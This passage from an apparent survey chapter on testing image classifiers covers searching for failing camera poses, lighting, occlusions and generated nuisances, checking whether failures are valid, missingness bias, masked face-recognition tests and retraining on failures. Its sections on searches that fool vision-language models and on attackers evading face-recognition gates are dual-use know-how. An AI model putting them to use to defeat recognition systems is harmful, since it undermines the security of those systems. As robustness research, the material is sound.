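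Finite differences may have outperformed random search largely because it used more queries. Each method ran for 100 iterations after the same kind of start. Random search rendered one pose per iteration. The finite-difference program represented each angle by its sine and cosine, giving nine numbers in all, so it needed 18 renders per iteration, or 1,800 in total. A fair comparison would also give random search 1,800 tries.

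Evolution strategies are a compromise between blind sampling and gradients. Madan and colleagues used a common one called CMA-ES in a method they named *CMA-Search*:

1. Start from the settings of a correctly labelled image and place a bell curve over the scene's numbers, centred on those settings.
2. Draw a batch of candidates from the curve, render them and query the classifier on each.
3. Stop if the classifier mislabels one of them.
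4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the classifier's confidence and keep those with the lowest.
5. Move the centre towards these candidates, stretch the curve in the directions that lowered confidence, and return to step 2.

The stretching helps when two numbers matter only in combination, such as when the camera must rise and tilt down at the same time. The method needs only queries and works even when the loss changes in jumps. Madan and colleagues had tried using gradients through a differentiable renderer, but had difficulty finding errors this way in scenes described by so few numbers.

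| Search | What it needs | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A renderer and the classifier's output | Rare failures |
| Finite differences | Two renders per number at each step | Flat or jagged losses, scenes with many numbers |
| Gradients through the renderer | A differentiable renderer and the classifier's weights | Noisy gradients, poorer pictures, heavy memory use |
| Evolution strategies | A batch of renders per round | Several separate failing regions, slow renderers |

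### Failures among the views used for training

The poses in Alcorn's study were mostly unlike anything in ImageNet, so missing training data could explain the errors. Madan and colleagues ruled out this explanation by rendering about half a million training images with random cameras and lights and drawing the test images from the same distribution. Each scene has one to four lights. Ten numbers describe the camera and eleven describe each light, for a total of 21 to 54 per scene.

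*CMA-Search* started from correctly labelled images and had 15 rounds to find an error by changing only the camera or only the lights. With a ResNet-18, it succeeded in 71% of camera searches, and the average change was 1.83% of the camera's range. Light searches succeeded in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. The table compares the success rates with each network's ordinary accuracy on random views. The "anti-aliased" and "truly shift-invariant" networks are designed to withstand small shifts, and DeiT is a vision transformer trained by a method that needs less data.

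| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Camera searches that found an error | Light searches that found an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

Each search result uses about 200 starting images, so its margin of error is about five to seven points. The results in the camera column closely follow ordinary accuracy. A network that mislabels a quarter of all random views must also mislabel many views close to those it gets right, and random steps of the same size might find many of these errors. The 71% figure is therefore weaker evidence of hidden flaws in an accurate classifier than it appears.

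Madan and colleagues plotted the errors by camera position, direction, tilt and field of view, and found no clear pattern. The networks failed about equally everywhere, unlike people, who have more trouble with upside-down objects and unusual viewpoints. If that is right, the networks had no region where failures gather, and a developer could not repair them by adding pictures from one range of camera settings. But each plot shows only one property of the camera, so a weakness that depends on a combination of settings might not show up.

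They also tested retraining, though only on artificial data without images. A network learned to separate two groups of points, each described by 100 numbers, with nearly perfect accuracy, but the search still found an error near every correctly classified point. After they added 20,000 of these errors to the 100,000 training points, the search still succeeded every time. They attribute this to the extra points coming from the same distribution, which meant that they only made the training set slightly larger. Robustness required almost a hundred times as much data with 100 numbers per point as with 20, and with 500 numbers, even 10 million points were not enough. Alcorn's retraining may have worked so well on familiar objects because a pose has only six numbers, so the training renders could cover the space of poses fairly densely.

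### Viewpoints of real objects

Both studies relied on 3D models made by artists. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) built their models from photographs, using a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a small network that learns an object's colour and density at every point in space. It learns from about 100 pictures and can then draw the object from new angles. The search covers six camera parameters, within limits meant to keep the object recognisable to people.

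Although a NeRF is differentiable, computing gradients for a single image of 400 by 400 pixels would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues therefore used an evolution strategy, with 50 renders in each of 100 rounds, or 5,000 per object.

Their program looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints, described by a distribution $p(v)$:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big] + \lambda\, H(p)$$

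Here $R(v)$ is the image from viewpoint $v$, $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution $p$, which grows as $p$ spreads out, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, $p$ would shrink to a single worst viewpoint.

ViewFool is closely related to the 2016 random walk. If $p$ could take any shape, the best choice would weight each viewpoint in proportion to $e^{L/\lambda}$. With the usual loss, that equals the confidence in the correct label raised to the power $-1/\lambda$. A Metropolis walk could sample from this distribution. ViewFool approximates it with one adjustable bump, which is easier to find but covers only one failing region per run. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) later used a mixture of several bumps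 and trained classifiers on the viewpoints it found. They report that this made the classifiers considerably more robust.

On 100 artist-made 3D models, a ResNet-50 mislabelled 19% of ordinary views, 54% of random views within the search limits, and 89% of views within the regions that ViewFool found. At the centres of those regions, it mislabelled the NeRF images of 98 of the 100 objects, and direct renders of the original models from the same viewpoints for 91. Most of the failures therefore came from the viewpoint rather than from flaws in the NeRF.

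The 54% that Dong and colleagues report for "random search" is the average error over 100 random views. Keeping the worst of those views for each object would have found a failure for most objects. ViewFool's real advantage is that it finds regions wide enough for someone holding a camera to hit. With the entropy term at $\lambda = 0.01$, yaw within a region had a standard deviation of 22°, compared with 5° without the term, while the share of failures fell only from 92% to 89%.

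They tried this with eight real objects. They photographed each one with a phone, ran the search, then filmed the object from around the predicted viewpoint. The network mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the video frames for seven objects, including a school bus, a keyboard and a pineapple. It labelled every frame of the eighth, an orange, correctly. Alcorn and colleagues also found that ball-like objects were much easier for a network to recognise, presumably because such objects look similar from every side.

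Dong and colleagues also published 10,000 of the bad views as a test set, ImageNet-V, and ran 40 classifiers on it. Most had 70% to 80% accuracy on ordinary views, and none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Networks trained against pixel noise also did poorly. Because the search targeted a ResNet-50, the set may be somewhat harder for similar networks than for others.

### Sliders in an image generator

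A renderer needs a 3D model of every object, and snow or fog is difficult to simulate. Image generators offer another way to define a nuisance. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a text description remains. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, added adjustable sliders to such a model, Stable Diffusion 2.0. Each slider is a small set of extra weights $\Delta w$, trained to capture the difference between, say, "red fox" and "red fox in heavy snow":

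$$w_s = w + s\,\Delta w$$

At $s = 0$ the generator draws an ordinary fox, and a larger $s$ adds more snow. The slider is inactive for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, when the generator sets the layout, so the fox mostly keeps its shape and position. Dünkel and colleagues trained 1,400 sliders, one for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 nuisances. Eight nuisances are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six are weather or airborne dust.

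For each starting image, the failure point is the lowest severity at which the classifier gives a wrong label:

$$s^* = \min\{\,s : f(X_s) \ne c\,\}$$

$X_s$ is the image at severity $s$ and $c$ is its class. This resembles Manitest's distance to the nearest failure, but it needs no search because only one number varies. The published set has six severities from 0 to 2.5, so it locates failure points only to the nearest half unit. A higher severity also doesn't always add more of the nuisance; according to an automatic measure, it did so in 73% of steps.

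Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can change with the severity of the nuisance. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the models it was compared with at low severity and more at high severity. Averaged over all 14 nuisances, a ResNet-50 was more accurate than a CLIP model on unshifted images (91% vs. 87%) but less accurate at the highest severity (72% vs. 81%). A developer who expects only light snow would not see these changes in a single average over all severities.

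Networks also fail differently under different nuisances. Errors increased gradually with snow, but many cartoon failures occurred abruptly at a severity of about 1.5. The researchers suggest that the networks may have switched to "comic book", an ImageNet class that would arguably be a defensible label.

### Removing images that no longer show the class

A slider at high strength can change a picture of a fox so much that it no longer shows a fox. Filtering out such pictures avoids wrongly counting them as classifier errors, but a careless filter would also discard difficult pictures that still show the class, making the classifier look more accurate than it is.

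The *CNS-Bench* filter runs four checks. Two use CLIP to measure how well the picture matches the texts "a picture of a fox" and "a picture of a fox in heavy snow". The other two compare the picture with its unshifted original, one using CLIP's image features and the other using those of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled pictures. The filter removes a picture if at least two checks flag it.

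To test the filter, people labelled about 2,700 doubtful snow and cartoon images. The filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed their class and 12% of those that still did. An earlier method, which used only CLIP's text matching, removed 90% and 36% respectively. In a separate check of 300 images from the finished set, people judged that three no longer showed their class.

The filter may favour classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2, because it keeps pictures whose CLIP and DINOv2 features still resemble the original's. These classifiers had some of the smallest accuracy losses in the study. Dünkel and colleagues avoided filters trained on ImageNet to reduce this kind of bias, but that does not help with these two families. Ranking the models again on the hand-labelled images would show how much the filter affects their order.

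The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of their generated images and ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. They didn't limit the generated images to ones the network had got wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether failures are especially valuable for training.

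### Searches on vision-language models

Recent searches often target vision-language models, which relate pictures to text and can often answer questions about them. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) needed only one photograph per object in *AdvDreamer Unveils*. Their program cuts out the object, fills in the background, estimates a 3D shape, changes its pose and uses a diffusion model to blend it back into the scene. CMA-ES adjusts the six numbers that describe the pose over 15 rounds. A separate network scores how natural each result looks, and the search favours high scores.

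The search reduced the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, from 98.0% to 18.0%, while random poses reduced it to 62.6%. Searching made much less difference for GPT-4o, a commercial model of the time. Its accuracy on questions about the pictures was 75.4% for the originals, 56.3% for random poses and 50.3% for poses found by searching against a CLIP model, so random poses caused about three quarters of the loss. Some of that loss may come from the editing rather than the pose. Editing the photographs in the same way without turning the object would separate the two effects, but the main results don't include this control.

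Ruan and colleagues also filmed 12 real objects in recreated bad poses, which gives an idea of how much the editing contributes. OpenCLIP labelled all the natural photographs correctly and none of the edited ones, but it was right on 51.3% of the video frames. The poses alone therefore caused many errors, though at a much lower rate than in the edited photographs. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in the data and in camera settings.

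The method is also slow. It takes 0.28 hours per photograph on one graphics card, so one pass over ImageNet's training pictures would take about 41 years, compared with about three days for STROKE.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, applied the same approach to light. They describe the lighting as a set of soft spots, each with four numbers for its horizontal and vertical position, brightness and radius:

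$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

$F(z)$ is the total light at point $z$. A diffusion model redraws the photograph under this light, and CMA-ES adjusts the $4N$ numbers to lower CLIP's confidence in the correct label. Two further terms are meant to keep the picture similar to the original and prevent the spots from merging into one. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting images considerably reduced the performance of several models, including LLaVA-1.6, which answers questions about pictures. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) concerns lighting that an attacker could set up in the real world.

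## When a failing configuration reveals a real weakness

Before a classifier goes into use, a tester may search for failures to identify conditions to avoid, choose between networks, and get some idea of which features a network relies on.

Testing on covered faces can help a buyer choose a face recognition system and set rules for its use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) compared 152 programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person, using US border-crossing photographs with digital masks drawn on the faces. With a mask that reached almost to the eyes and hid about 70% of the face, the best programs wrongly rejected about 5% of genuine matches, up from 0.3% without masks. Some programs that rejected under 1% of bare faces rejected 10% to 40% of masked ones, so a buyer could not have chosen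 well from the bare-face results alone. For the median program submitted during the pandemic, a mask in the usual position raised wrongful rejections about twentyfold, but a mask below the nose raised them only about sixfold. A border agency could therefore ask travellers to pull their masks down briefly.

Inferring which features a network relies on is harder. Fawzi and Frossard concluded from their boxes that the nose is important to a face-recognition network, which assumes that the boxes caused errors by hiding the nose rather than by adding something misleading. Any use of the failures also assumes that the correct label has not changed.

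### Whether the correct label survives

An occluding box can hide the only evidence for the correct answer. If two car models differ only in their rear lights, nobody can tell them apart when a small box covers the lights, so a wrong answer does not reveal a weakness in the classifier.

Limiting the covered area prevents some of these cases, but the limit should apply to the share of the object that is covered, because a box covering 5% of a photograph can completely hide a small bird. To calculate that share, testers need an object mask, which records the pixels that belong to the object.

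A classifier's failure can reveal a real weakness even when most of the object is hidden, because people may still recognize the object. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, pasted animals, furniture and other objects over five types of vehicle, usually hiding 60% to 80% of the vehicle. People named 93.3% correctly, while the best of three standard convolutional networks managed 62.6%. The human figure excludes 5,359 typed answers that matched none of the five types or more than one. Counting all of these as errors would lower it to about 73%, still above the network's score.

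People did less well when the obstructions were real. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, cropped objects from video frames and sorted them into 23 classes, such as parrot, zebra and fish. On a sample of these pictures, people correctly labelled 94.7% of fully visible objects but only 80.0% of those that were more than half hidden. A classifier's error on an object that is more than half hidden is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The best network scored 77.2% on these objects, but the sample had only 184 pictures of them, so its gap with people could be due to chance.

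The most direct check is to ask people to label each failing picture. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call a test picture valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid picture can still have the wrong expected label. If a test generator alters a handwritten 5 until everyone reads it as a 6, the classifier is right to answer 6, even though the test expects 5. Riccio and Tonella had 220 people judge pictures from five test generators and found that the generators did not always preserve the label.

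Automatic checks, like the *CNS-Bench* filter, take less effort than human judgement. The ones that Riccio and Tonella studied accepted 84% of the generated pictures and agreed with people 78% of the time. They use a network trained to reconstruct the training pictures, and they reject any picture that it reconstructs badly. They can misjudge simple pictures that look unlike the training set but are still clear to people, and this may well include a digit with a black box over one corner. For boxes, human judgement is probably worth the effort. The judges should see only the covered picture, because seeing the original or a suggested answer would make the object easier to recognise.

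*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) counts errors, valid errors and label-preserving errors separately. These counts can differ greatly. Suppose a program makes 1,000 pictures and the classifier gets 200 of them wrong. If people can recognise something in 160 of those (valid errors) but see the original class in only 120 (label-preserving errors), the rate of real errors is 12% instead of 20%.

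An error on an unrecognisable picture can still reveal a weakness if the network is very confident. When a box hides a whole goldfinch, a good classifier should spread its confidence over many labels. A network that is 95% confident in "leopard" is overconfident, whatever the box hides.

### Missing evidence or a misleading box

A black box removes part of the picture, but it also adds four straight edges and a block of uniform colour that the network may never have seen in training. *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, 2022) illustrates these two effects with two imaginary networks that tell cats from trucks. One recognises cats only by their pointed ears, so a box over the ears makes it fail. The other uses the whole animal but has learned to associate long horizontal and vertical edges with trucks. The same box makes it classify the cat as a truck,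 even though it could recognise the cat without the ears.

In *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion*, Marcu (2022) covered CIFAR-10 pictures with rectangles and recorded which wrong labels became more common. Ordinary networks tended to label the covered pictures as trucks. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett removed the trucks and trained new networks on the other nine classes, the networks mislabeled covered pictures as boats instead.

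The same occluding box can mislead one network more than another, which matters when comparing networks. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett measured this effect with an index that is high when wrong answers shift towards one label consistently across five networks trained from different random starts. With black rectangles on CIFAR-10, the index was 1.25 for ordinary networks and 0.11 for networks trained with FMix, which pastes irregular pieces of one training picture into another.

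*OASIC* also separates the two effects. It hid the same parts of cars under plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble, so the same information was missing each time. Vegetation and rubble did more harm than smoke or grey, and maps of the regions that influenced the network suggest why. Under grey covers the network still relied on the visible parts of the car, but under vegetation and rubble it often responded to the cover itself. Plain boxes are therefore less misleading than many real objects, though they are not neutral.

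### The iOcclusion measure

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett proposed a measure, iOcclusion, that is meant to depend less on the appearance of the cover. It compares a network's lead on training pictures over test pictures with and without covers:

$$\text{iOcclusion}_p=\left|\frac{A(D^{p}_{\text{train}})-A(D^{p}_{\text{test}})}{A(D_{\text{train}})-A(D_{\text{test}})}\right|$$

$A$ is accuracy, $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{test}}$ are the training and test pictures, and the superscript $p$ marks versions with $p$% of the pixels covered. The reasoning is that a robust network can still recognise familiar training pictures when they are partly covered, so the gap between its training and test accuracy stays large, while a fragile network does badly on both sets. For example, if covering pixels reduces training accuracy from 100% to 50% and test accuracy from 94% to 48%, the gap shrinks from 6 points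 to 2 and the score is 2/6, or about 0.33.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with patterned patches covering 30% of each picture. MixUp blends two whole training pictures, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one into another. "Fixed masks" is a version of FMix that uses only three irregular shapes throughout training.

| Training method | Accuracy on covered pictures | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|
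| Ordinary | 48.0% | 0.21 |
| MixUp | 58.7% | 0.57 |
| Fixed masks | 60.8% | 1.20 |
| CutMix | 76.6% | 1.09 |
| FMix | 78.0% | 1.46 |

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett designed the fixed masks to produce a network that copes with missing pixels but reacts to unfamiliar edges. Its accuracy is similar to that of the MixUp network, but its iOcclusion score is similar to those of the CutMix and FMix networks. The researchers take this as evidence that iOcclusion reduces the influence of edges.

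However, a higher score isn't always better. A network whose accuracy doesn't fall at all when pictures are covered keeps its usual lead, so it scores 1. The FMix network scored 1.46 although it got 22% of the covered pictures wrong.

A useless network can also score fairly well on iOcclusion. Marcu trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, so they could only memorise the training set and guess on new pictures. With half of each picture covered, the ones trained with FMix had an iOcclusion of about 0.48, more than twice the ordinary network's score in the table. Marcu regards this as an advantage, because the measure picks up robustness that test accuracy misses. For someone choosing a network, it is a reason to report iOcclusion only alongside accuracy. The measure also requires the training pictures, which a buyer may not have, and it doesn't show whether any particular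 failing box reveals a real weakness.

### Missingness bias and the search for important features

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in tools that explain a network's decisions by covering parts of a picture and treating them as missing. The network also reacts to the cover, and the resulting distortion is called missingness bias.

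Jain and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked them out one by one. A ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new labels had little to do with the original ones. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first, which suggests that the black squares themselves did more harm than the loss of the image content they covered.

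Other fill colours gave very similar results. Blurring the squares reduced the bias, but a blurred region still shows some of its contents. The bias was also weaker with very large squares, so a search with three big boxes is probably less affected than one with dozens of small strokes.

The fill colour can change which features appear important. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, covers many random combinations of regions and scores each region by its effect on the network's answer. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. The top-ranked regions for one colour matched those for another barely more often than random choices would. The nose finding is based on boxes of one colour, so it needs to be checked with others.

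A vision transformer allows a cleaner test because a tester can leave out some of its picture squares instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept its original answer much longer, and when the answer did change, the new label was usually related to the old one. After finding a failing box, a tester could omit the squares under it and run the network again. If the error remains, missing evidence is enough to explain it; otherwise, the box itself must have contributed.

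This test doesn't work for convolutional networks because they need an unbroken image. Retraining a ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out greatly reduced its bias, but the tester would then be testing a different network from the one being deployed.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found a cheaper correction. In their example, a vision transformer correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan but answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts, with the tumour still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer with and without masking:

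$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of original pictures that receive label $c$, and $q_c$ is the same share for the masked pictures. If a network labels half of the original scans as "tumour" but only 10% of the masked scans, the bias is 0.37. The bias is zero when the shares don't change.

This measure alone can't show whether an answer is biased, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer when a mask hides the tumour. But Sridhar and colleagues saw the same shift towards "healthy" when they left uncovered the central squares, where tumours are most likely.

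Their correction adjusts only the network's raw outputs $z$, replacing them with $Wz+b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the answers on masked pictures match those on the originals as closely as possible. This often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole network. The success of such a simple adjustment suggests that the network often still extracts the evidence it needs but weights the labels wrongly when part of the picture is black.

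If a dark phone in front of a face causes an error, the user gets a wrong answer whether the phone hid the nose or added a misleading edge, so a tester listing conditions to avoid should include the phone. A tester who wants to claim that hiding a particular feature caused the error should repeat the test with the box in several colours, and also with a box of the same size beside the object. Jain and colleagues ran a test like the second one on 21,634 photographs containing people. They removed the people, except where they overlapped another labelled object, and checked whether the network still found the other objects. A ResNet-50's answers about those objects changed more when the people were blacked out than a vision transformer's did when the image squares covering the people were left out of its input.

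### Accidents and attacks

A failing configuration can be too rare to matter as an accident but still be useful to an attacker. Suppose one in 100,000 likely configurations makes a face-recognition gate fail, and 10,000 people with partly covered faces use the gate every day. The gate will fail by accident about once every ten days. An attacker who finds one of these configurations at home can use it on every visit if it still works in front of a camera, but many covers do not.

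To estimate how often accidents will happen, testers should draw configurations at random from a realistic prior, use a new picture each time, and count the errors. If 3,000 draws produce no error, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Failures found by a search can't be used for this estimate. A security test, by contrast, should use the best available search and report how much access to the classifier and how many queries the search had. It should also distinguish avoiding recognition from passing as a chosen person, because passing as a chosen person is much harder with a few plain boxes.

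The mask study shows why the kind of error matters as well. Ngan and colleagues set each program to accept no more than one stranger in 100,000. When only one of the two photographs showed a mask, most programs accepted slightly fewer strangers than without masks. When both did, many programs rejected fewer genuine travellers, but most accepted 10 to 100 times as many strangers, or between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. None of these strangers was trying to pass as someone else, so the figures don't measure how well a determined impostor could do.

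Accidental failures can also recur. Ngan and colleagues point out that a second attempt may not help if a program has a systematic problem with masks. A 5% rejection rate could mean that everyone is rejected occasionally or that the same few people are rejected every time, and the average does not distinguish the two.

Ignoring rare accidental failures is safe only if the prior is right, and priors go out of date. In 2019, a reasonable prior for face coverings at airports in most countries would have given surgical masks very little weight. When a search finds a serious failure in an unlikely region, the developer at least learns what to watch for if conditions change.

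### Whether boxes predict errors behind real objects

Kassaw and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of artificial and natural occlusion. They trained 14 versions of image classifiers only on unobstructed objects, then tested them on real obstructions and on five artificial kinds, including black boxes. The table shows accuracy for five of the 14. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and the other three are transformers.

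| Network | Fully visible | Up to half hidden: real | Up to half hidden: black box | Over half hidden: real | Over half hidden: black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 75.5% | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| ViT | 80.0% | 65.9% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 25.8% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 72.9% | 86.2% | 57.4% | 74.8% |
| Swin with MixUp | 89.4% | 76.0% | 88.2% | 59.7% | 78.9% |

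For most networks, tests with black boxes underestimate how much real obstructions reduce accuracy. DeiT was just as accurate with a box covering up to half of the object as with no box, but its accuracy fell by 13 points with real obstructions. Part of this gap may come from other differences between the pictures. The researchers added the boxes to pictures of fully visible objects, while the pictures with real obstructions show different objects, often in more crowded scenes.

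The plain ViT did far worse with black boxes than with real obstructions. VGG-16 beat it by a wide margin on boxes, but ViT was five points better on real obstructions, so someone choosing between them using boxes would pick the model that handles real obstructions worse. DeiT has nearly the same design as ViT, so ViT's weakness probably comes from its training.

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial covers are a reasonable substitute for real ones when ranking networks. Their evidence is a statistical test of whether the six kinds of cover rank the networks consistently, which gave a very strong result. But five of the six kinds were artificial. If those five had agreed perfectly and the real covers had ranked the networks at random, the test would still typically have been highly significant.

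Correlating the published rankings shows that tests with black boxes predict how the networks rank under real obstructions fairly well. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the correlation is 0.87 when up to half of the object is hidden and 0.95 when more is hidden. Accuracy on fully visible objects predicts the ranking about as well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.93, so the box test added almost nothing to an ordinary accuracy test for choosing among these 14 networks.

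How transformers compare with convolutional networks also depends on the type of occlusion. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* found that the two had similar accuracy on unoccluded vehicles, but that transformers did substantially better when artificial occlusions were scattered over the image. With the real occlusions in the table, ViT and ResNet-50 started at almost the same accuracy and lost almost the same amount. Swin and DeiT did better than both, but they were already better on fully visible objects.

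A search that uses only boxes to hide parts of an image is particularly likely to miss weaknesses to scattered covers. Kassaw and colleagues compared solid grey boxes with grids and slanted lines, which resemble a fence or branches in front of an object. When much of the object was hidden, a Swin network did nearly as well as people on images with boxes but fell well behind them on images with grids and lines. Its disadvantage was greater when the covering pieces were up to 4 pixels wide than when they were at least 8 pixels wide. The researchers suggest that small pieces spoil many of the squares into which the network divides an image, while a large piece covers whole squares that the network can ignore.

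Improvements on images occluded by plain masks don't always carry over to images occluded by objects. Zhu and colleagues tested an older network, AlexNet, with an added memory that fills in missing features. On pictures with plain masks, the memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8%. On vehicles behind pasted objects, AlexNet scored 46.0% with the memory and 50.0% without it.

None of these studies searched for the most harmful position of a cover, so they don't show whether boxes placed by a search predict natural errors better than randomly placed ones. A tester could check this by photographing the scene with a real object held where the search placed its box. Until then, a box that makes the classifier fail is best treated as a suggestion of what to photograph. Where the likely obstructions are known, as in a factory or an operating theatre, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett say that testing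 directly with those objects could be safer.

### What a report of failures should state

A useful report gives readers enough detail to repeat the search and judge the errors for themselves. It should include:

- the version of the network, how the testers chose the pictures, and how many the network labelled correctly before any change
- the nuisance space and the prior, with the value of every constant
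- the search method, its starting points and its total number of queries, including queries on pictures where it found nothing
- the share of the object hidden in each failure, the wrong label and the network's confidence in it
- how many of the failing pictures people could still label correctly, and what those people saw
- the results for the same box in other colours and for a box of equal size beside the object
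- the error rate for random draws from the prior, with a margin of error, kept apart from the success rate of the search
- which failures happened again when the testers photographed real objects.

It should also name the conditions the testers left out. Ngan and colleagues do this well, stating that all their masks were digital and of one colour, and that they did not study glasses or other eye protection. They also explain that a real dark mask, unlike a digital one, might make a camera brighten the whole picture and overexpose the area around the eyes. They therefore advise anyone running a face-recognition system to measure its accuracy on their own images of people wearing real masks.

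## Retraining as a loop: worst-case augmentation

A developer can use failing configurations to repair a classifier in two ways. The simpler one is to collect a set of failures, add them to the training pictures and train the network a little longer. The other is to search again at every training step, so that the network always trains on configurations it currently performs poorly on.

### Why a fixed set of failures goes stale

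Searching at every step means solving two nested problems:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\theta \in \Theta} L(w,\, T_\theta x,\, y)\Big]$$

This is worst-case augmentation. It uses the same formula as pixel-noise adversarial training, except that the maximum is over a few nuisance parameters instead of a change to every pixel. $T_\theta x$ is the picture $x$ under configuration $\theta$, $\Theta$ is the set of allowed configurations, and $w$ again stands for the network's weights. Ordinary random augmentation replaces the maximum with an average.

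The formula contains no prior, so a rare configuration in $\Theta$ counts as much as a common one if it has the highest loss. Retraining on samples from the 2016 random walk, as Fawzi and Frossard suggested, would be milder, because the walk weights each configuration by both its prior and its miss probability.

The hardest configuration depends on the weights $w$, which change during training. Suppose a network fails on digits turned 20° to the left, and a developer adds a thousand such digits to the training set. The network soon labels them correctly, and their loss falls almost to zero, so they hardly affect the weights. If the network also fails on digits turned to the right, or starts to, the fixed training set contains nothing that would correct it.

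### Retraining a car detector in rounds

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) repeats the simpler method several times on squeezeDet, a network that draws a box around each car in a road picture. An image generator pastes up to three cars onto a road photograph. Fourteen numbers set the road, the cars and their positions, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the generator places the cars itself, every picture comes with correct labels.

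Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that the network finds. After training on 1,500 generated pictures, the detector had precision and recall of about 98% on new random ones. Dreossi and colleagues then drew random configurations and kept the pictures on which either measure fell below 75%. They added some of these failures to the training set and held back others for testing. The table gives precision and recall on the held-back failures from each round.

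| Round | Before retraining | After retraining | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% / 79.8% | 82.0% / 92.2% | 6 hours |
| 2 | 59.2% / 84.1% | 82.2% / 91.9% | 14 hours |
| 3 | 53.1% / 70.2% | 87.9% / 94.7% | 26 hours |

Retraining improved the detector on the failures found in each round, but the next search still found new ones. The search kept only pictures with poor results, so the low figures before retraining don't mean that the detector was getting worse. Search time is a better sign of progress. Each search took longer than the last, and the researchers stopped a fourth after more than 50 hours, so failures had probably become rarer. Performance on ordinary test pictures improved slightly, to over 99%.

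To speed up the search, Dreossi and colleagues kept an error table, with a row for each failure and columns for properties such as car model, road and brightness. White Porsches, yellow Corvettes and light green Fiats appeared most often, as did a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When they used the table to restrict the sampler's settings, it found 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling.

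Part of their analysis is inconsistent. For numerical properties such as brightness, they compute the direction in which the failures vary most. They first say that a property with a large share in this direction hardly matters to the detector, but later treat a large share as a sign of weakness. The guided sampler still found three times as many failures, so the table was useful in practice.

Retraining on failures also worked better than standard augmentation with crops, flips and blur. On a mixture of failures from several samplers, the original detector had 64.1% precision and 76.3% recall. Standard augmentation raised these to 69.9% and 81.4%, while adding 750 randomly found failures raised them to 77.0% and 88.2%. Adding only 250 failures found by guided sampling gave almost the same result. However, the failures were new scenes, while standard augmentation only altered old ones. Adding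 750 new random scenes without selecting for failure would show how much the selection contributed.

### A search inside the training step

In the same year as their random walk, Fawzi and Frossard worked with two IBM researchers to put a different search inside the training loop. In *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification*, Fawzi, Samulowitz and colleagues explain the idea with a classifier trained on only two pictures, a centred vertical line and a centred horizontal one. To score a new picture, it adds up the brightness of the pixels where the vertical line was and subtracts the brightness of those where the horizontal line was. A positive score means "vertical".

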